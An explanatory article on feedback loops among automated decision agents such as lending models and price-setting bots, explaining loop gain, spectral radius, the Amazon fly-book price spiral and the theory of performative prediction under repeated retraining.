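# Feedback Loops Among Automated Decision Agents: When Errors Are Corrected and When They Grow

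## How automated agents come to learn from one another

A feedback loop among automated decision agents exists when one system's decisions change the data that another system receives, and the effects eventually come back to the first. Banks use such systems to approve loans and set interest rates, online shops to set prices, and property websites to estimate what a house is worth. Operators usually build and test each system as if its decisions did not affect the data it receives. When many systems act on the same people and markets, each system's data partly reflects the decisions of the others, including their mistakes, which can then die out, persist or grow.

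### A lender, a seller and some terms

A decision agent is a system that takes in data and issues a price, valuation, approval or answer without a person deciding each case. It need not be sophisticated. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on agents built from large language models but also counts rule-based automation as a form of agent.

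A lender's scoring model estimates from an applicant's records how likely repayment is, and the lender approves anyone who scores above a threshold. An online seller's agent is usually a repricer, a program that changes prices automatically. *Pricing Algorithms Out of the Box* (Calzolari and Hanspach, 2025) catalogues these products, which range from fixed rules to self-learning AI. Rule-based tools remain far more common in e-commerce than learning ones, according to *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026). By 2017, a European Commission inquiry had already found that 53% of retailers tracked competitors' online prices and that almost 70% of those used automatic software to do it, according to the National Law Review.

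An error by either agent is the difference between its estimate or decision and the one it would make if it knew all the facts. The lender errs when it overestimates a reliable borrower's risk, and the seller errs when it misjudges what customers would pay.

The term "closed loop" comes from control engineering. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a companion to a textbook on feedback, defines a closed loop as systems connected in a cycle, so that each influences the other, and an open loop as the same systems with the cycle broken. The lender is in a closed loop if it builds the next version of its model using repayment records from loans it approved. The seller is in one if its price changes a rival's price, which then changes its own.

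Errors can accumulate without a feedback loop. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which the language model GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. The model could answer about 96% of factual questions correctly at the start, but under 60% by the eighth rewrite. This was a one-way chain. In a feedback loop, the errors also return to the starting point, so the next round begins with them.

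Retraining means refitting a model on newly collected data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) describes it as the usual way to cope when a deployed model changes its own future data, and also as the step that completes the feedback loop by fitting the model to the data it changed. The effect of retraining then depends heavily on how much of the new data is outside data, meaning observations that don't depend on the agents' own earlier outputs. For a small lender, a region's unemployment rate is outside data, but the lender's own past refusals are not.

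A British visa-screening tool shows what can happen when an operator treats past decisions as if they were outcomes. According to Actuaries Digital's *Beware the algorithmic feedback loop*, the tool rated applicants green, amber or red based on past visa breaches, and officers were more likely to refuse people from groups with high risk ratings. Later updates of the model counted refusals as breaches, so a refusal could raise the whole group's rating for the next round, even though it was no evidence that the person would have broken the rules. The tool was scrapped in 2020 because of the prospect of legal challenges over accusations of racism.

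Drift is change over time in the data a deployed model receives, or in the relation between its inputs and the outcomes. Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, distinguish drift with outside causes, such as an ageing population, from performative drift, which the deployed model causes. A lender that raises its rates can change both the data and the relation between inputs and outcomes, because different people apply and a given applicant becomes more likely to default on the higher repayments. Successful use of a model can also cause drift. Actuaries Digital describes insurers that sort injured workers by expected length of claim and assign them different treatment. If the treatment works, the high-risk group no longer looks high-risk in the records, and a careless refit could lead the insurer to withdraw the treatment that helped them.

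The distinction between outside and performative drift becomes less clear when there are several agents. When a rival bank updates its model and starts taking the best applicants, the lender notices only that its own applicants have got worse. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that designers who consider one system at a time tend to ignore such shifts, or at best treat them as coming from outside.

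### Three ways agents become coupled

Agents are most visibly coupled when one takes another's output as its input. Hillenbrand and colleagues built an experimental version of the dashboards that sellers use to set up repricing algorithms. Each participant chose a starting price from 2 to 10, a rule for when the rival had the lower price, a rule for when it did not, and an instruction for what to do at the limits. Two algorithms then took turns for 50 periods. If both start at 10 with the rule "go one below the rival", the price drops to 9, then 8, and reaches the floor of 2 on the eighth move, even though costs and customers have not changed. If the instruction at the floor is to return to the maximum, the price then jumps to 10 and starts falling again.

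Other rules can raise prices. In that experiment, the average price was highest when the dashboard offered a ready-made tit-for-tat rule. Field data show both effects. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* found that firms adopting repricing tools cut their prices by 16.93% and that market prices fell by 9.67%. It also found that vendors had developed "resetting" strategies, regularly raising prices in the hope that competitors would follow. So knowing that agents are linked is little help in predicting whether prices will rise or fall.

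Sometimes nobody knows that two systems are linked. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, uses the term "undeclared consumers" for systems that use a model's logged predictions without the owner's knowledge. The paper also warns that if an input has been miscalibrated for a long time, the model that uses it has probably adjusted to the fault, so silently correcting the input can make that model worse.

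Agents that never exchange data can still affect each other because they act on the same market or the same applicants. Sculley and colleagues imagine two stock-prediction models at two unconnected investment companies. A bug in one model changes what its company buys, which influences the other company's bidding and buying. The standard historical case is the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and trading volume was almost eight times that of the day before. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* treats the crash as a feedback loop among trading algorithms, but notes that later studies found that high-frequency algorithms contributed to it and did not cause it. In lending, banks' agents affect each other through the pool of applicants, because people whom one bank refuses apply at another.

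The third way agents become coupled is through training data. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) study models that learn partly from each other's outputs, for example a captioning model that writes text for images and an image generator that trains on image–text pairs. Developers can create this link just by scraping the web, without any agreement between them. Credit data can create a similar link, because a lender that buys repayment histories is buying the results of other lenders' approvals.

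These couplings differ in speed. A repricer can respond at its next update, while an error in training data affects a model only when it is next refit, which may be months away. Sculley and colleagues consider the slow loops harder to detect and address.

### Where a decision re-enters the process

Coupling explains how an effect gets from one agent to another, but not which part of the decision process the effect changes. The consequences differ a good deal depending on the part. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts loops by which part they affect.

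They break the process into steps. A person enters the sample with characteristics that matter for the decision but that the lender cannot observe directly, such as a real capacity to repay. The lender observes features that stand in for them, such as a credit score. A model uses these features to make a prediction, and a threshold turns the prediction into a decision. Later the person repays or defaults, and that outcome may join the data for the next model. The decision can feed back at five places in this process. Their examples come mostly from lending, college admissions and recommendation, but the scheme also applies to an online seller's prices.

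| Loop | What the decision changes | Lending | Online selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up | A group that meets many refusals stops applying | Shoppers who met high prices stop visiting |
| Individual | The person's real characteristics | Getting or not getting a loan alters later creditworthiness | Constant discounts lower what a shopper is willing to pay |
| Feature | The observed stand-ins | Repaying a loan raises the credit score, defaulting lowers it | Discounts swell a purchase history that the model uses as a sign of loyalty |
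| Outcome | The result itself | A higher interest rate makes default likelier | A temporary price cut brings sales that later count as strong demand |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | The lender learns about repayment only from loans it granted | The seller learns about demand only at prices it charged |

Pagan and colleagues acknowledge that much of the literature conflates the individual and feature loops. An applicant who opens several credit lines to look more creditworthy has changed a feature but not their ability to repay. Pagan and colleagues call a loop "adversarial" when people respond strategically in this way, without implying malice.

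A high interest rate that causes a default creates an outcome loop only if someone later reuses the default, for instance as training data. A model loop can arise only if the decision affects whether an applicant's result reaches the data. Underwriting meets this condition because a lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

The scheme assumes one decision-maker, but a second agent can affect the process at the same points. If Bank B starts refusing more people, some of them will apply to Bank A, which changes A's sample. If B charges a shared customer a very high interest rate, that customer may default on A's loan too, and the default will enter A's data as a fact about the customer, even though B's rate contributed to it.

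### Correction, entrenchment and amplification

Once an error is in a loop, three things can happen to it, and discussions of "runaway" algorithms often confuse them. Suppose that 8% of a group of borrowers would default but a lender's model predicts 12%, an error of four percentage points.

Correction means that the error shrinks as new data contradict it. If the lender keeps lending to the group on terms that do not themselves cause defaults, the new records show a default rate of around 8%, and the next refit lowers the estimate.

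Entrenchment means that an error persists because the loop produces no data that could correct it. If the lender refuses every group with an estimated default rate above 10%, it collects no repayment records from a group estimated at 12%, and that estimate can stay at 12% through any number of refits.

Amplification means that the error grows as it travels around the loop. Suppose the lender refuses 10% of the group and, like the visa tool, counts refusals as bad outcomes. Of the other 90%, 8% default, so the records show 17.2% bad outcomes. If the lender reacts by refusing 25% of the group, the records next show 31%. The error has grown from 4 percentage points to 9.2 and then to 23, although the borrowers are the same people. The loop gain, the factor by which one trip around the loop multiplies the error, was 2.3 on the first trip and 2.5 on the second.

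Correction and entrenchment of an error can look identical to an operator, because the model eventually stops changing in both cases. A self-fulfilling prediction is even harder to detect. In Fybish and Susnjak's example, a bank charges a high rate because its model expects a default, and the high rate causes the default. Any check against the records will then show that the forecast was accurate. Other predictions are self-negating, such as the traffic forecasts Hardt mentions, which send so many drivers down the recommended road that they jam it.

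The older labels "positive" and "negative" feedback do not help much. Engineers call a loop "positive" if it magnifies its inputs, while some other writers may call the same loop "negative" because its consequences are bad. Pagan and colleagues note that even in the engineering sense, positive feedback is certain to cause instability only in linear systems, because a limit such as saturation can stop the growth in nonlinear ones. They also note that negative feedback does not guarantee stability.

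They also ran all five loops in a simulated recommender system with 1,000 users in two groups. The system predicted interest in a single item from past clicks, recommended the item when the prediction exceeded 0.5, and retrained after each round. The results went in both directions:

- With the feature loop, the system began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. New clicks carried accurate information, and the bias was gone after 50,000 steps.
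- With the model loop, the system got data only on users to whom it had recommended the item. Its error soon vanished for the keener group and lingered for the other. It cleared there in the end only because noise lifted a few members over the threshold.
- With the outcome loop, there was no bias at the start. Recommendations made clicks likelier and their absence made them less likely, and after about 10,000 steps the predictions had settled roughly 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other.
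- With the sampling loop, users who got no recommendation left, and newcomers resembled those who stayed. One group shrank from 504 members to 89 and remained at that level.
- With the individual loop, recommendations changed what people liked, and the two groups' interests moved apart.

A loop can therefore reduce bias as well as create or deepen it. The outcome loop created a fault where there had been none and then held it steady, so feedback does not only magnify existing faults. In the individual loop, the widening gap was no longer an estimation error by the end, because the users' interests had changed. These results come from simulations with convenient assumptions. The feature loop reduced bias because its new clicks were assumed to measure interest correctly. If they had carried the same bias as the old clicks, retraining could not have corrected it.

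## Loop gain: the number that decides whether an error shrinks or grows

The lender that counted its own refusals as bad outcomes had a loop gain of 2.3 on one trip and 2.5 on the next. If the gain stays the same from round to round, it settles what happens to the error. Write e(t) for the error in round t and g for the gain:

e(t+1) = g × e(t)

With a gain of g, the error after t rounds is g^t times its starting size. If a seller's agent sets a price $10 too high, a gain of 0.5 reduces the error to $5, then $2.50, then $1.25. A gain of 1 keeps it at $10, which is entrenchment. A gain of 1.5 increases it to $15, then $22.50, then $33.75.

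The gain is negative when an agent overcorrects, so a price that is too high in one round is too low in the next. At a gain of −0.5, the error goes from +$10 to −$5 to +$2.50 and dies out. At −1 it swings between +$10 and −$10 forever, and at −1.5 the swings get wider. An error disappears only if the gain is between −1 and 1.

An error may disappear very slowly. At a gain of 0.95, it takes 14 rounds to halve. For a lender that refits its model once a year, that is 14 years, and anyone who watched for only two or three years would have trouble telling whether the error was being corrected or becoming entrenched.

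### Several agents at once

With several agents, one number is no longer enough, because each agent's next error can depend on its own current error and on everyone else's. A table of responses, or matrix, records all of these effects. QuantEcon's *Eigenvalues and Eigenvectors*, a free online economics lecture, works through a matrix that can serve as an example for two agents, A and B:

| | For each unit of A's error now | For each unit of B's error now |
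|---|---|---|
| A's next error | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B's next error | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Some mixtures of the two errors keep their proportions from round to round, and each round multiplies the whole mixture by a fixed number, called an eigenvalue of the matrix. The largest absolute value among the eigenvalues is the spectral radius, which plays the role of g. All errors eventually die out if it is below 1, wherever they started, and almost any small error eventually grows if it is above 1. In this example it is about 0.58.

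Testing each agent separately can miss errors that grow when the agents interact. Suppose A and B each retain 0.6 of their own error and pick up 0.5 of the other's each round. Alone, either agent would lose 40% of its error per round and pass the test. Together, they have a spectral radius of 1.1, so an error they share grows by 10% per round.

When two agents respond only to each other, the calculation is simpler. An error travels from A to B and back, so the gain for the round trip is the product of the two responses. If B triples any error it receives from A but A takes over only a fifth of B's, the gain is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 and the loop is stable. (If both update at the same moment, each round is half a trip and the spectral radius is the square root of the product, which is below 1 in exactly the same cases.)

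The number of agents matters too, even if they all follow the same rule. The standard example is a model in which firms choose how much to produce, each assuming that its rivals will repeat their last output. With a straight-line demand curve and constant unit costs, a firm does best to produce half a unit less for each extra unit it expects from its rivals. Cánovas, Puu and Ruiz, in *The Cournot-Theocharis Problem Reconsidered*, set out the resulting matrix for n firms, whose largest eigenvalue in absolute value is −(n−1)/2. With two firms this is −0.5, so errors shrink. With three it is −1 and output oscillates forever, and with four it is −1.5 and the swings grow.

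More agents don't always mean more instability, however. Matsumoto and Szidarovszky (2014), in *Theocharis Problem Reconsidered in Differentiated Oligopoly*, did the same analysis for sellers who set prices for products that partly substitute for one another. They found that prices are stable for any number of sellers. The more rivals a seller has, the less it responds to each, which keeps the largest eigenvalue below one half. Their model assumes that sellers know their demand curves and work out the best reply, whereas many real repricers multiply a rival's price by a constant.

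### The $23.7 million book

In April 2011, two Amazon sellers were offering new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology, for more than $1 million each. Used copies started at $35.54. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out the sellers' pricing rules by watching the page, as he describes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

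Each rule made some sense by itself. Profnath presumably wanted to be slightly cheaper than its only competitor for a new copy. Eisen's guess about bordeebook is that it did not own the book, and set a price high enough to buy profnath's copy if an order came in. The trouble was the product of the two numbers:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

Both prices therefore rose by almost 27% a round and doubled about every three days. They peaked on April 18, when the more expensive copy was listed at $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Eisen did not see the start of the spiral, but if it began near those lower prices, it would have taken about 51 rounds, or about seven weeks, to reach the peak.

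Lowering a price does not change the loop gain. Anderson reports in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* that the book was back up to $237.19 by April 23. No whole number of rounds at the old multipliers gives that price, so somebody may have adjusted a rule, but the price was clearly climbing again.

A gain below 1 would not have led the sellers to a sensible price either. Neither rule contained a cost, an estimate of demand or any other amount in dollars, so the only price at which the two rules agree is zero. If bordeebook had also undercut its rival by 0.17%, the gain would have been just under 1 and both prices would have slowly fallen towards zero. The sellers needed both a lower gain and outside information about what the book was worth.

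A small change would have supplied both. If bordeebook gave half the weight to its usual multiple of profnath's price and half to a fixed cost of $100, the gain would fall by half, to about 0.63. From any starting point, the prices would settle at around $137 for bordeebook and $136 for profnath. If bordeebook's price started at $23.7 million, it would be within a dollar of its final level after 38 rounds.

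### A stable loop can still be wrong

The repaired loop still depends on an accurate cost figure. If it uses $100 when the true cost is $90, the $10 error raises bordeebook's final price by $13.67, because part of the error returns through profnath's price every day.

The general case is an agent that adds the same bias, b, in every round:

e(t+1) = g × e(t) + b

QuantEcon's *Dynamics in One Dimension* shows that if the gain g is between −1 and 1, the error settles at b/(1−g), where b is the bias added each round, whatever the starting error. With a gain of 0.8, a bias of 2% and no starting error, the error is 2% after the first round, 3.6% after the second and 4.9% after the third. It levels off at 10% because the loop then passes on 8% each round and the bias adds 2%.

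| Loop gain | What is left of a single 10% error after ten rounds | Where a standing 2% bias settles |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 4% |
| 0.8 | 1.1% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 6% | 40% |
| 1 | 10% | Nowhere: it grows by 2 points a round |
| 1.1 | 26% | Nowhere: it grows faster each round |

The estimates from the loop in the third row are steady but 10% off, and they return to that error after a disturbance or a reset. An operator who looks only for runaway behaviour will miss the problem. To lower the error, the operator has to reduce the bias or the gain. In this case, either halving the bias or cutting the gain from 0.8 to 0.6 brings the error down to 5%.

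The formula is very sensitive when the gain is close to 1, which makes it hard to apply to gains estimated from data, as researchers have done in the housing market. If the estimate is 0.9, give or take 0.05, the loop could multiply a standing bias by anything from about 7 to 20.

An agent's bias also spreads to agents that did not cause it. If A in the QuantEcon matrix has a standing bias of 2% and B has none, A's error settles at 3.9% and B's at 3.4%. An auditor comparing their results would find them about equally bad, and could spend a long time looking for a fault that B does not have.

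Retraining can destabilize a loop of this kind. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (Bos and Bosi, 2026) models a society whose members pass on information, some of it from an AI system. For illustration, suppose people get 30% of their information from the AI, checking and forgetting remove 20% of errors per round, and circulation among people multiplies errors by 1.4. If the AI has a fixed bias, society's error settles at 1.11 times that bias. If the AI instead retrains on what society believes, it learns from a source slightly more wrong than itself, so its own error rises and society's rises in response. The spectral radius is now above 1, so both errors keep growing.

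The AI in the model keeps a share of its previous error at each retraining, which represents older training data. This share does not appear in the condition for stability. Keeping old data slows the change in errors but does not affect whether they shrink or grow, because the old data contain the AI's earlier errors and are not outside data. The model is a linear approximation for small errors, so the result that errors grow "without limit" should not be taken literally.

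A low gain also doesn't mean there will be few errors, because gain describes only whether existing errors shrink or grow. In *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Parks and Alharthi (2026) gave copies of a small language model a 12-step bookkeeping task in three arrangements. In the chain, each agent handed its result to the next. In the other two, four agents worked on every step and a judge or a vote combined their answers. The chain had the largest total error, about 2,094 against 1,241 and 1,184, even though it contains no loop and so has a spectral radius of zero. Every agent made small new mistakes, and nothing averaged them out. Parks and Alharthi call this a case study, since it covers one model, one task and three arrangements, but the distinction between making new errors and amplifying existing ones follows from the mathematics.

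### Delays

The effect of a delay depends on what the agents do. In the Amazon loop, a delay would only have slowed the price's growth. If the sellers had updated their prices weekly instead of daily, the book would have taken about a year to reach $23.7 million.

Delay is more dangerous when an agent tries to correct an error using old readings. Suppose a price is $10 too high and the agent subtracts the whole error it observes each round. With current data, this removes the error in one round. With data one round old, the agent subtracts $10 a second time after the error has already gone. The error then cycles through $10, $10, $0, −$10, −$10, $0 forever. With data two rounds old, the swings grow, first to −$20 and then to +$40. Smaller corrections help. An agent that removes only a quarter of the observed error each round, using data one round old, brings the price smoothly back to the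 right level.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, looked for this effect on a working 5G test network with simulated radio. One agent claimed more capacity for a group of users whenever their connection was slow. The other saved energy by reducing the total capacity whenever part of it was idle. Near the point where both agents meet their targets, the loop gain is the product of the two agents' responses. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue that if the gain exceeds 1 and the readings are late, each agent keeps adjusting in the same direction until its earlier changes show up in the data, so the pair overshoot and end up in a cycle. The agents acted every 5 seconds, and the loop delay was about 7 seconds.

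With both agents running, total capacity moved over a range of 8.4 units on average after the first 40 seconds. A program that blocked conflicting or too frequent changes reduced this to 0.4, but the reduction is weaker evidence about delay than it seems. Only the energy agent could change total capacity, and there was no run with that agent alone, so some of the movement might have happened without a second agent. When the load rose again later in the run, capacity moved in three of the five repetitions. Of the 548 changes the program blocked, 537 would have made the capacity promised to users exceed the total, and only 11 came too soon after an earlier change.

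### Limits and large errors

Every growing price or error rate eventually hits a limit, such as a cap, a budget or the 100% maximum for a probability. Engineers call this saturation. If bordeebook had capped its price at $500, the spiral from $134.97 would have hit the cap in the sixth round and stayed there. Operators use caps and circuit breakers to stop this growth, but a cap only turns a growing error into a constant one. The book would still have been far too expensive, even though the listing would have looked stable.

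A limit can also turn growing swings into a permanent cycle. In the model of firms choosing output, production can't fall below zero. Cánovas and colleagues show that with five or more firms with equal costs, almost any starting point leads to the same cycle, in which all the firms produce nothing in one period and each produces as much as a monopolist would in the next.

A loop's gain can change as an error approaches its limit, as when a false claim spreads among language-model agents. In the model from *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), agents read one another's messages, and each message that relies on the claim has some chance of convincing its reader. While few agents hold the claim, their number grows by a constant factor per round, which depends on the spectral radius of the network of who reads whom. As more agents adopt the claim, fewer are left to convince and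 growth slows. In the four arrangements that Xie and colleagues fitted to experiments, between 82% and 100% of agents held the false claim at the end, so someone who began measuring then would find no growth despite the widespread error.

A gain measured for errors of one size may not hold for another. QuantEcon's example is a rule that squares a number every round. Starting from 0.9, the sequence falls to 0.81, 0.66 and 0.43 on its way to zero, but from 1.1 it rises to 1.21, 1.46 and 2.14 and keeps growing. Mathematicians call the resting point at zero locally stable because the sequence returns to it after small disturbances but not after large ones.

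In some markets, small disturbances are the most dangerous. Reid and colleagues imagine a few energy or insurance sellers and a large number of buying agents that all switch to the cheapest offer. When prices are nearly equal, a tiny price cut brings one seller a surge of customers. That seller then raises its price, and the customers all move to the next seller, which does the same. A larger cut would have little more effect, because the number of customers is limited.

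Lending has the opposite problem. The lender refuses any group whose estimated default rate is above 10%. If it estimates 9% for a group whose true rate is 8%, it keeps lending, and new repayment records correct the estimate, so the gain is below 1. If it estimates 12%, it stops lending to the group and gets no new records that could correct the error, so the gain is exactly 1. An operator who tested the loop only with a one-point error would see it disappear and would not learn that a four-point error persists.

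## Retraining several models that change what they predict

The two multipliers in the Amazon sellers' pricing rules determine their loop gain. A model that its operator keeps retraining has no such multiplier, and its loop gain depends instead on how far its predictions change the data and how closely the next fit follows the data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed the standard theory of such loops in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where saying "I apologize" performs an apology rather than describing one, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*.

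θ denotes a model's parameters, the numbers that fitting adjusts. The distribution map, D, gives the data that appear once the operator deploys a model. For a lender, D(θ) describes who applies under the scoring model θ, what their records look like and how they repay. The lender sees data only for the models it has deployed, so it does not know the whole map. A model's performative risk is its average loss (a numerical penalty for prediction errors) on the data its own deployment produces.

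### Stable and optimal models

A model is performatively stable if refitting it to the data it produces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. An example with borrowers, adapted from Perdomo and colleagues' biased coin, shows how the two can differ.

Suppose a lender has two equally large groups of borrowers. If the lender's forecasts had no effect, 70% of the first group and 30% of the second would repay. But a higher forecast brings better terms, so each percentage point the forecast is above 50% raises the group's actual repayment rate by 0.2 points, and each point below 50% lowers it by 0.2.

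A model fitted to the old records forecasts rates of 70% and 30% for two groups, and its use changes the actual rates to 74% and 26%. After a refit, the rates become 74.8% and 25.2%. The loop gain is 0.2, so further refits quickly approach 75% and 25%. At that point the forecasts match the actual rates exactly, but the gap between the groups has grown from 40 points to 50.

The optimal model forecasts repayment rates of 83.3% and 16.7%, but the actual rates are 76.7% and 23.3%. Its average squared error is still lower than the stable model's, at 0.1833 against 0.1875, because its exaggerated forecasts push both groups' repayment rates closer to 0% or 100%, which makes outcomes easier to predict. The model is optimal only for the lender's loss, and the weaker borrowers do worse under it than under the stable model.

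Stability is much easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that an operator can test stability by refitting one model to the data it produced, whereas proving optimality means comparing the model with every alternative, each on the data it would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie close together if the model's influence is weak and the loss is well behaved. With stronger influence, their bound on the distance can be too loose to help. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case in which retraining reliably converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

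### When one model settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

The three quantities are:

- **Sensitivity (ε)** limits how far the data move when the model changes. Perdomo and colleagues measure this with the earth mover's distance, the least work it takes to turn one distribution into another, counting how much data has to move and how far. If raising a parameter by 1 shifts every applicant's reported income by 0.2 units, ε is at least 0.2.
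- **Smoothness (β)** limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change. A large β means that a small shift in the data can tilt the loss a lot.
- **Strong convexity (γ)** is the minimum curvature of the loss. If the loss is a bowl, fitting finds its lowest point. Tilting a steep bowl barely moves that point, but tilting a shallow one moves it far.

If the model changes by one unit, the data move by at most ε, the slope of the loss changes by at most εβ, and the best fit moves by at most εβ/γ. This last number is the loop gain, and retraining must converge if it is below 1. For a single forecast scored by squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is ε < 1.

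If the loss isn't curved, retraining may never settle, even when the model has almost no influence on the outcome. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' counterexamples, θ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the outcome is ε times θ, and the loss is proportional to the outcome times θ. This loss is a straight line in θ, so it is lowest at one end of the range. If θ starts out positive, the outcome is positive and retraining moves θ to −1. The outcome is then negative, so the next retraining moves θ to 1. For any positive ε, however small, the model keeps alternating between −1 and 1.

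The condition covers the worst case, so a model may still settle when ε exceeds γ/β, but its operator no longer has a guarantee. The operator can try to restore the guarantee by raising γ, for instance with a penalty on large parameters. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, warn that this can eliminate the meaningful stable points.

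Outside data are another remedy. Lee and Zrnic (2026) show in *Partially Performative Prediction* that if a share α of the data does not depend on the model, the upper bound on the loop gain is multiplied by 1 − α. If a quarter of the data come from outside, a bound of 1.2 becomes 0.9. The stable point then moves whenever the outside world changes, so retraining has to follow it, which it does poorly if the changes are rapid.

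### Several agents predicting the same outcome

Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, studied n agents that all predict one outcome, y, from the same features, x:

y = (θ0 − λ1θ1 − … − λnθn) · x + noise

Here θ0 is the relation between features and outcome that would hold without the agents, θi is agent i's model and λi is its influence. All the influences are positive, so the outcome moves against the predictions. Piliouras and Yu give the example of hedge funds that forecast a price, where λi is fund i's capital. The collective influence, L, is the sum of all the λi. Unlike in the lending example, a stable set of models is also optimal, because the predictions change the average outcome but not how uncertain the outcome is.

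A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows why L matters. Used-car dealers forecast the resale price of one type of car, and the higher a dealer's forecast, the more cars it buys. The extra stock later lowers the price. Without this effect the car would sell for $20,900, and each dollar in one dealer's forecast takes $0.30 off the price. Every dealer then replaces its forecast with the latest price, all at the same moment. If they share a forecast θ, the next one is

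θ′ = θ0 − Lθ

With three dealers, L is 0.9 and the stable price is $11,000. With four, L is 1.2 and the stable price is $9,500. The table shows how far the forecasts are from the stable price if they all start $100 too high.

| Round | Three dealers | Four dealers | Four dealers, moving halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +$100 | +$100 | +$100 |
| 1 | −$90 | −$120 | −$10 |
| 2 | +$81 | +$144 | +$1 |
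| 3 | −$73 | −$173 | −$0.10 |
| 10 | +$35 | +$619 | less than a cent |

The loop gain is −L, so three dealers converge and four oscillate ever more widely. The fourth dealer raises L because it brings its own capital. If it had only taken over part of the other dealers' business, L would still be 0.9.

### How slower updating helps

The last column of the table shows dealers who move only half of the way from their old forecast to the latest price. If they move a fraction η of the way, the loop gain becomes

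1 − η(1 + L)

This stays above −1 as long as η is below 2/(1 + L). Four dealers therefore settle if they move less than about 91% of the way. Ten such dealers, with an L of 3, would settle only if they moved less than halfway.

Slower updating works here because the dealers overshoot. It cannot stabilize a self-fulfilling loop, such as the one between default forecasts and interest rates. If that loop has a gain of +1.2 and the lenders move halfway at each refit, the gain falls only to 1.1, so the error still grows, but more slowly. Bos and Bosi's model of AI and society has this form, which is why keeping old training data did not stabilize it.

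Old data do help in loops that overshoot. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) discusses a case in which the outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most 1/2, and 0 otherwise. A model that refits only to the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A model that starts at 0 and averages all past outcomes moves to 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and 3/5, and approaches the optimal forecast of 1/2. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) finds more generally that including data from earlier deployments makes retraining converge for a broader class of problems, and often faster.

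### From stability to chaos

Piliouras and Yu's agents adjust their models gradually. In each round, an agent shifts weight towards the features that would have lowered its loss, and its learning rate sets the size of the shift. Piliouras and Yu proved that, under some technical conditions, the models of any fixed group of agents converge to the stable point if the learning rates are small enough, even if the agents use different rates and start from different models.

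Conversely, they proved that for any fixed learning rate shared by all the agents, however small, the system is chaotic when the agents' collective influence exceeds a certain level, which they call a carrying capacity. Operators who choose a cautious rate for today's market could therefore lose stability later because other agents have entered, even if nobody has changed an algorithm.

The proof establishes Li–Yorke chaos, named after the mathematicians Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke. Such a system has an uncountable set of starting points where the paths from any two repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and repeatedly separate by more than some fixed distance. It also has repeating cycles of every length. The system contains no randomness, so someone who knew the starting point exactly could calculate its whole future, but a tiny measurement error can ruin a long-range forecast.

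The agents in the proof use two features, start with identical models and make identical updates. The chaos therefore comes from their combined influence rather than from disagreement among them, and a single agent with enough influence can also produce it.

In Piliouras and Yu's simulation, the stable point puts 70% of the weight on the first feature. With a learning rate of 0.05 and an L of 14, a model that starts with 20% there moves to almost 100%, then 84%, 39%, 98% and 47%, without settling. Their formula gives a loop gain of about −2.15 near the stable point. At this learning rate, the stable point stops attracting nearby models once L exceeds about 8.5. Cutting the rate to one-fifth raises that limit to about 47. The chaotic behaviour persisted when the agents estimated their adjustments from noisy samples.

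### Conditions for a whole market

Real competitors rarely see exactly the same data. In *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022), each player has its own data, which depend on every player's model. In one of the paper's examples, passengers compare prices across ride-share apps, so the demand each platform observes depends on its rivals' forecasts as well as its own.

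When several players train models that affect the data they predict, two kinds of equilibrium are possible. In a performatively stable equilibrium, no player would change its model after refitting it to the current data. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing its model, even if it took into account how the data would respond. A ride-hailing platform can reach a performatively stable equilibrium by refitting its model to last week's rides, but it has to learn how its own prices affect demand to find a Nash equilibrium.

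Narang and colleagues' condition for retraining to reach a stable equilibrium extends the single-model condition. It assigns each player a ratio, which is the sensitivity of its data to everyone's models times the smoothness of its loss, divided by the loss's strong convexity. Retraining converges if the squares of these ratios add up to less than 1. If every ratio is 0.4, six players meet the condition with a total of 0.96, but seven fail it with 1.12. For the car dealers, the condition reduces to L < 1, and their forecasts stop converging exactly when L reaches 1.

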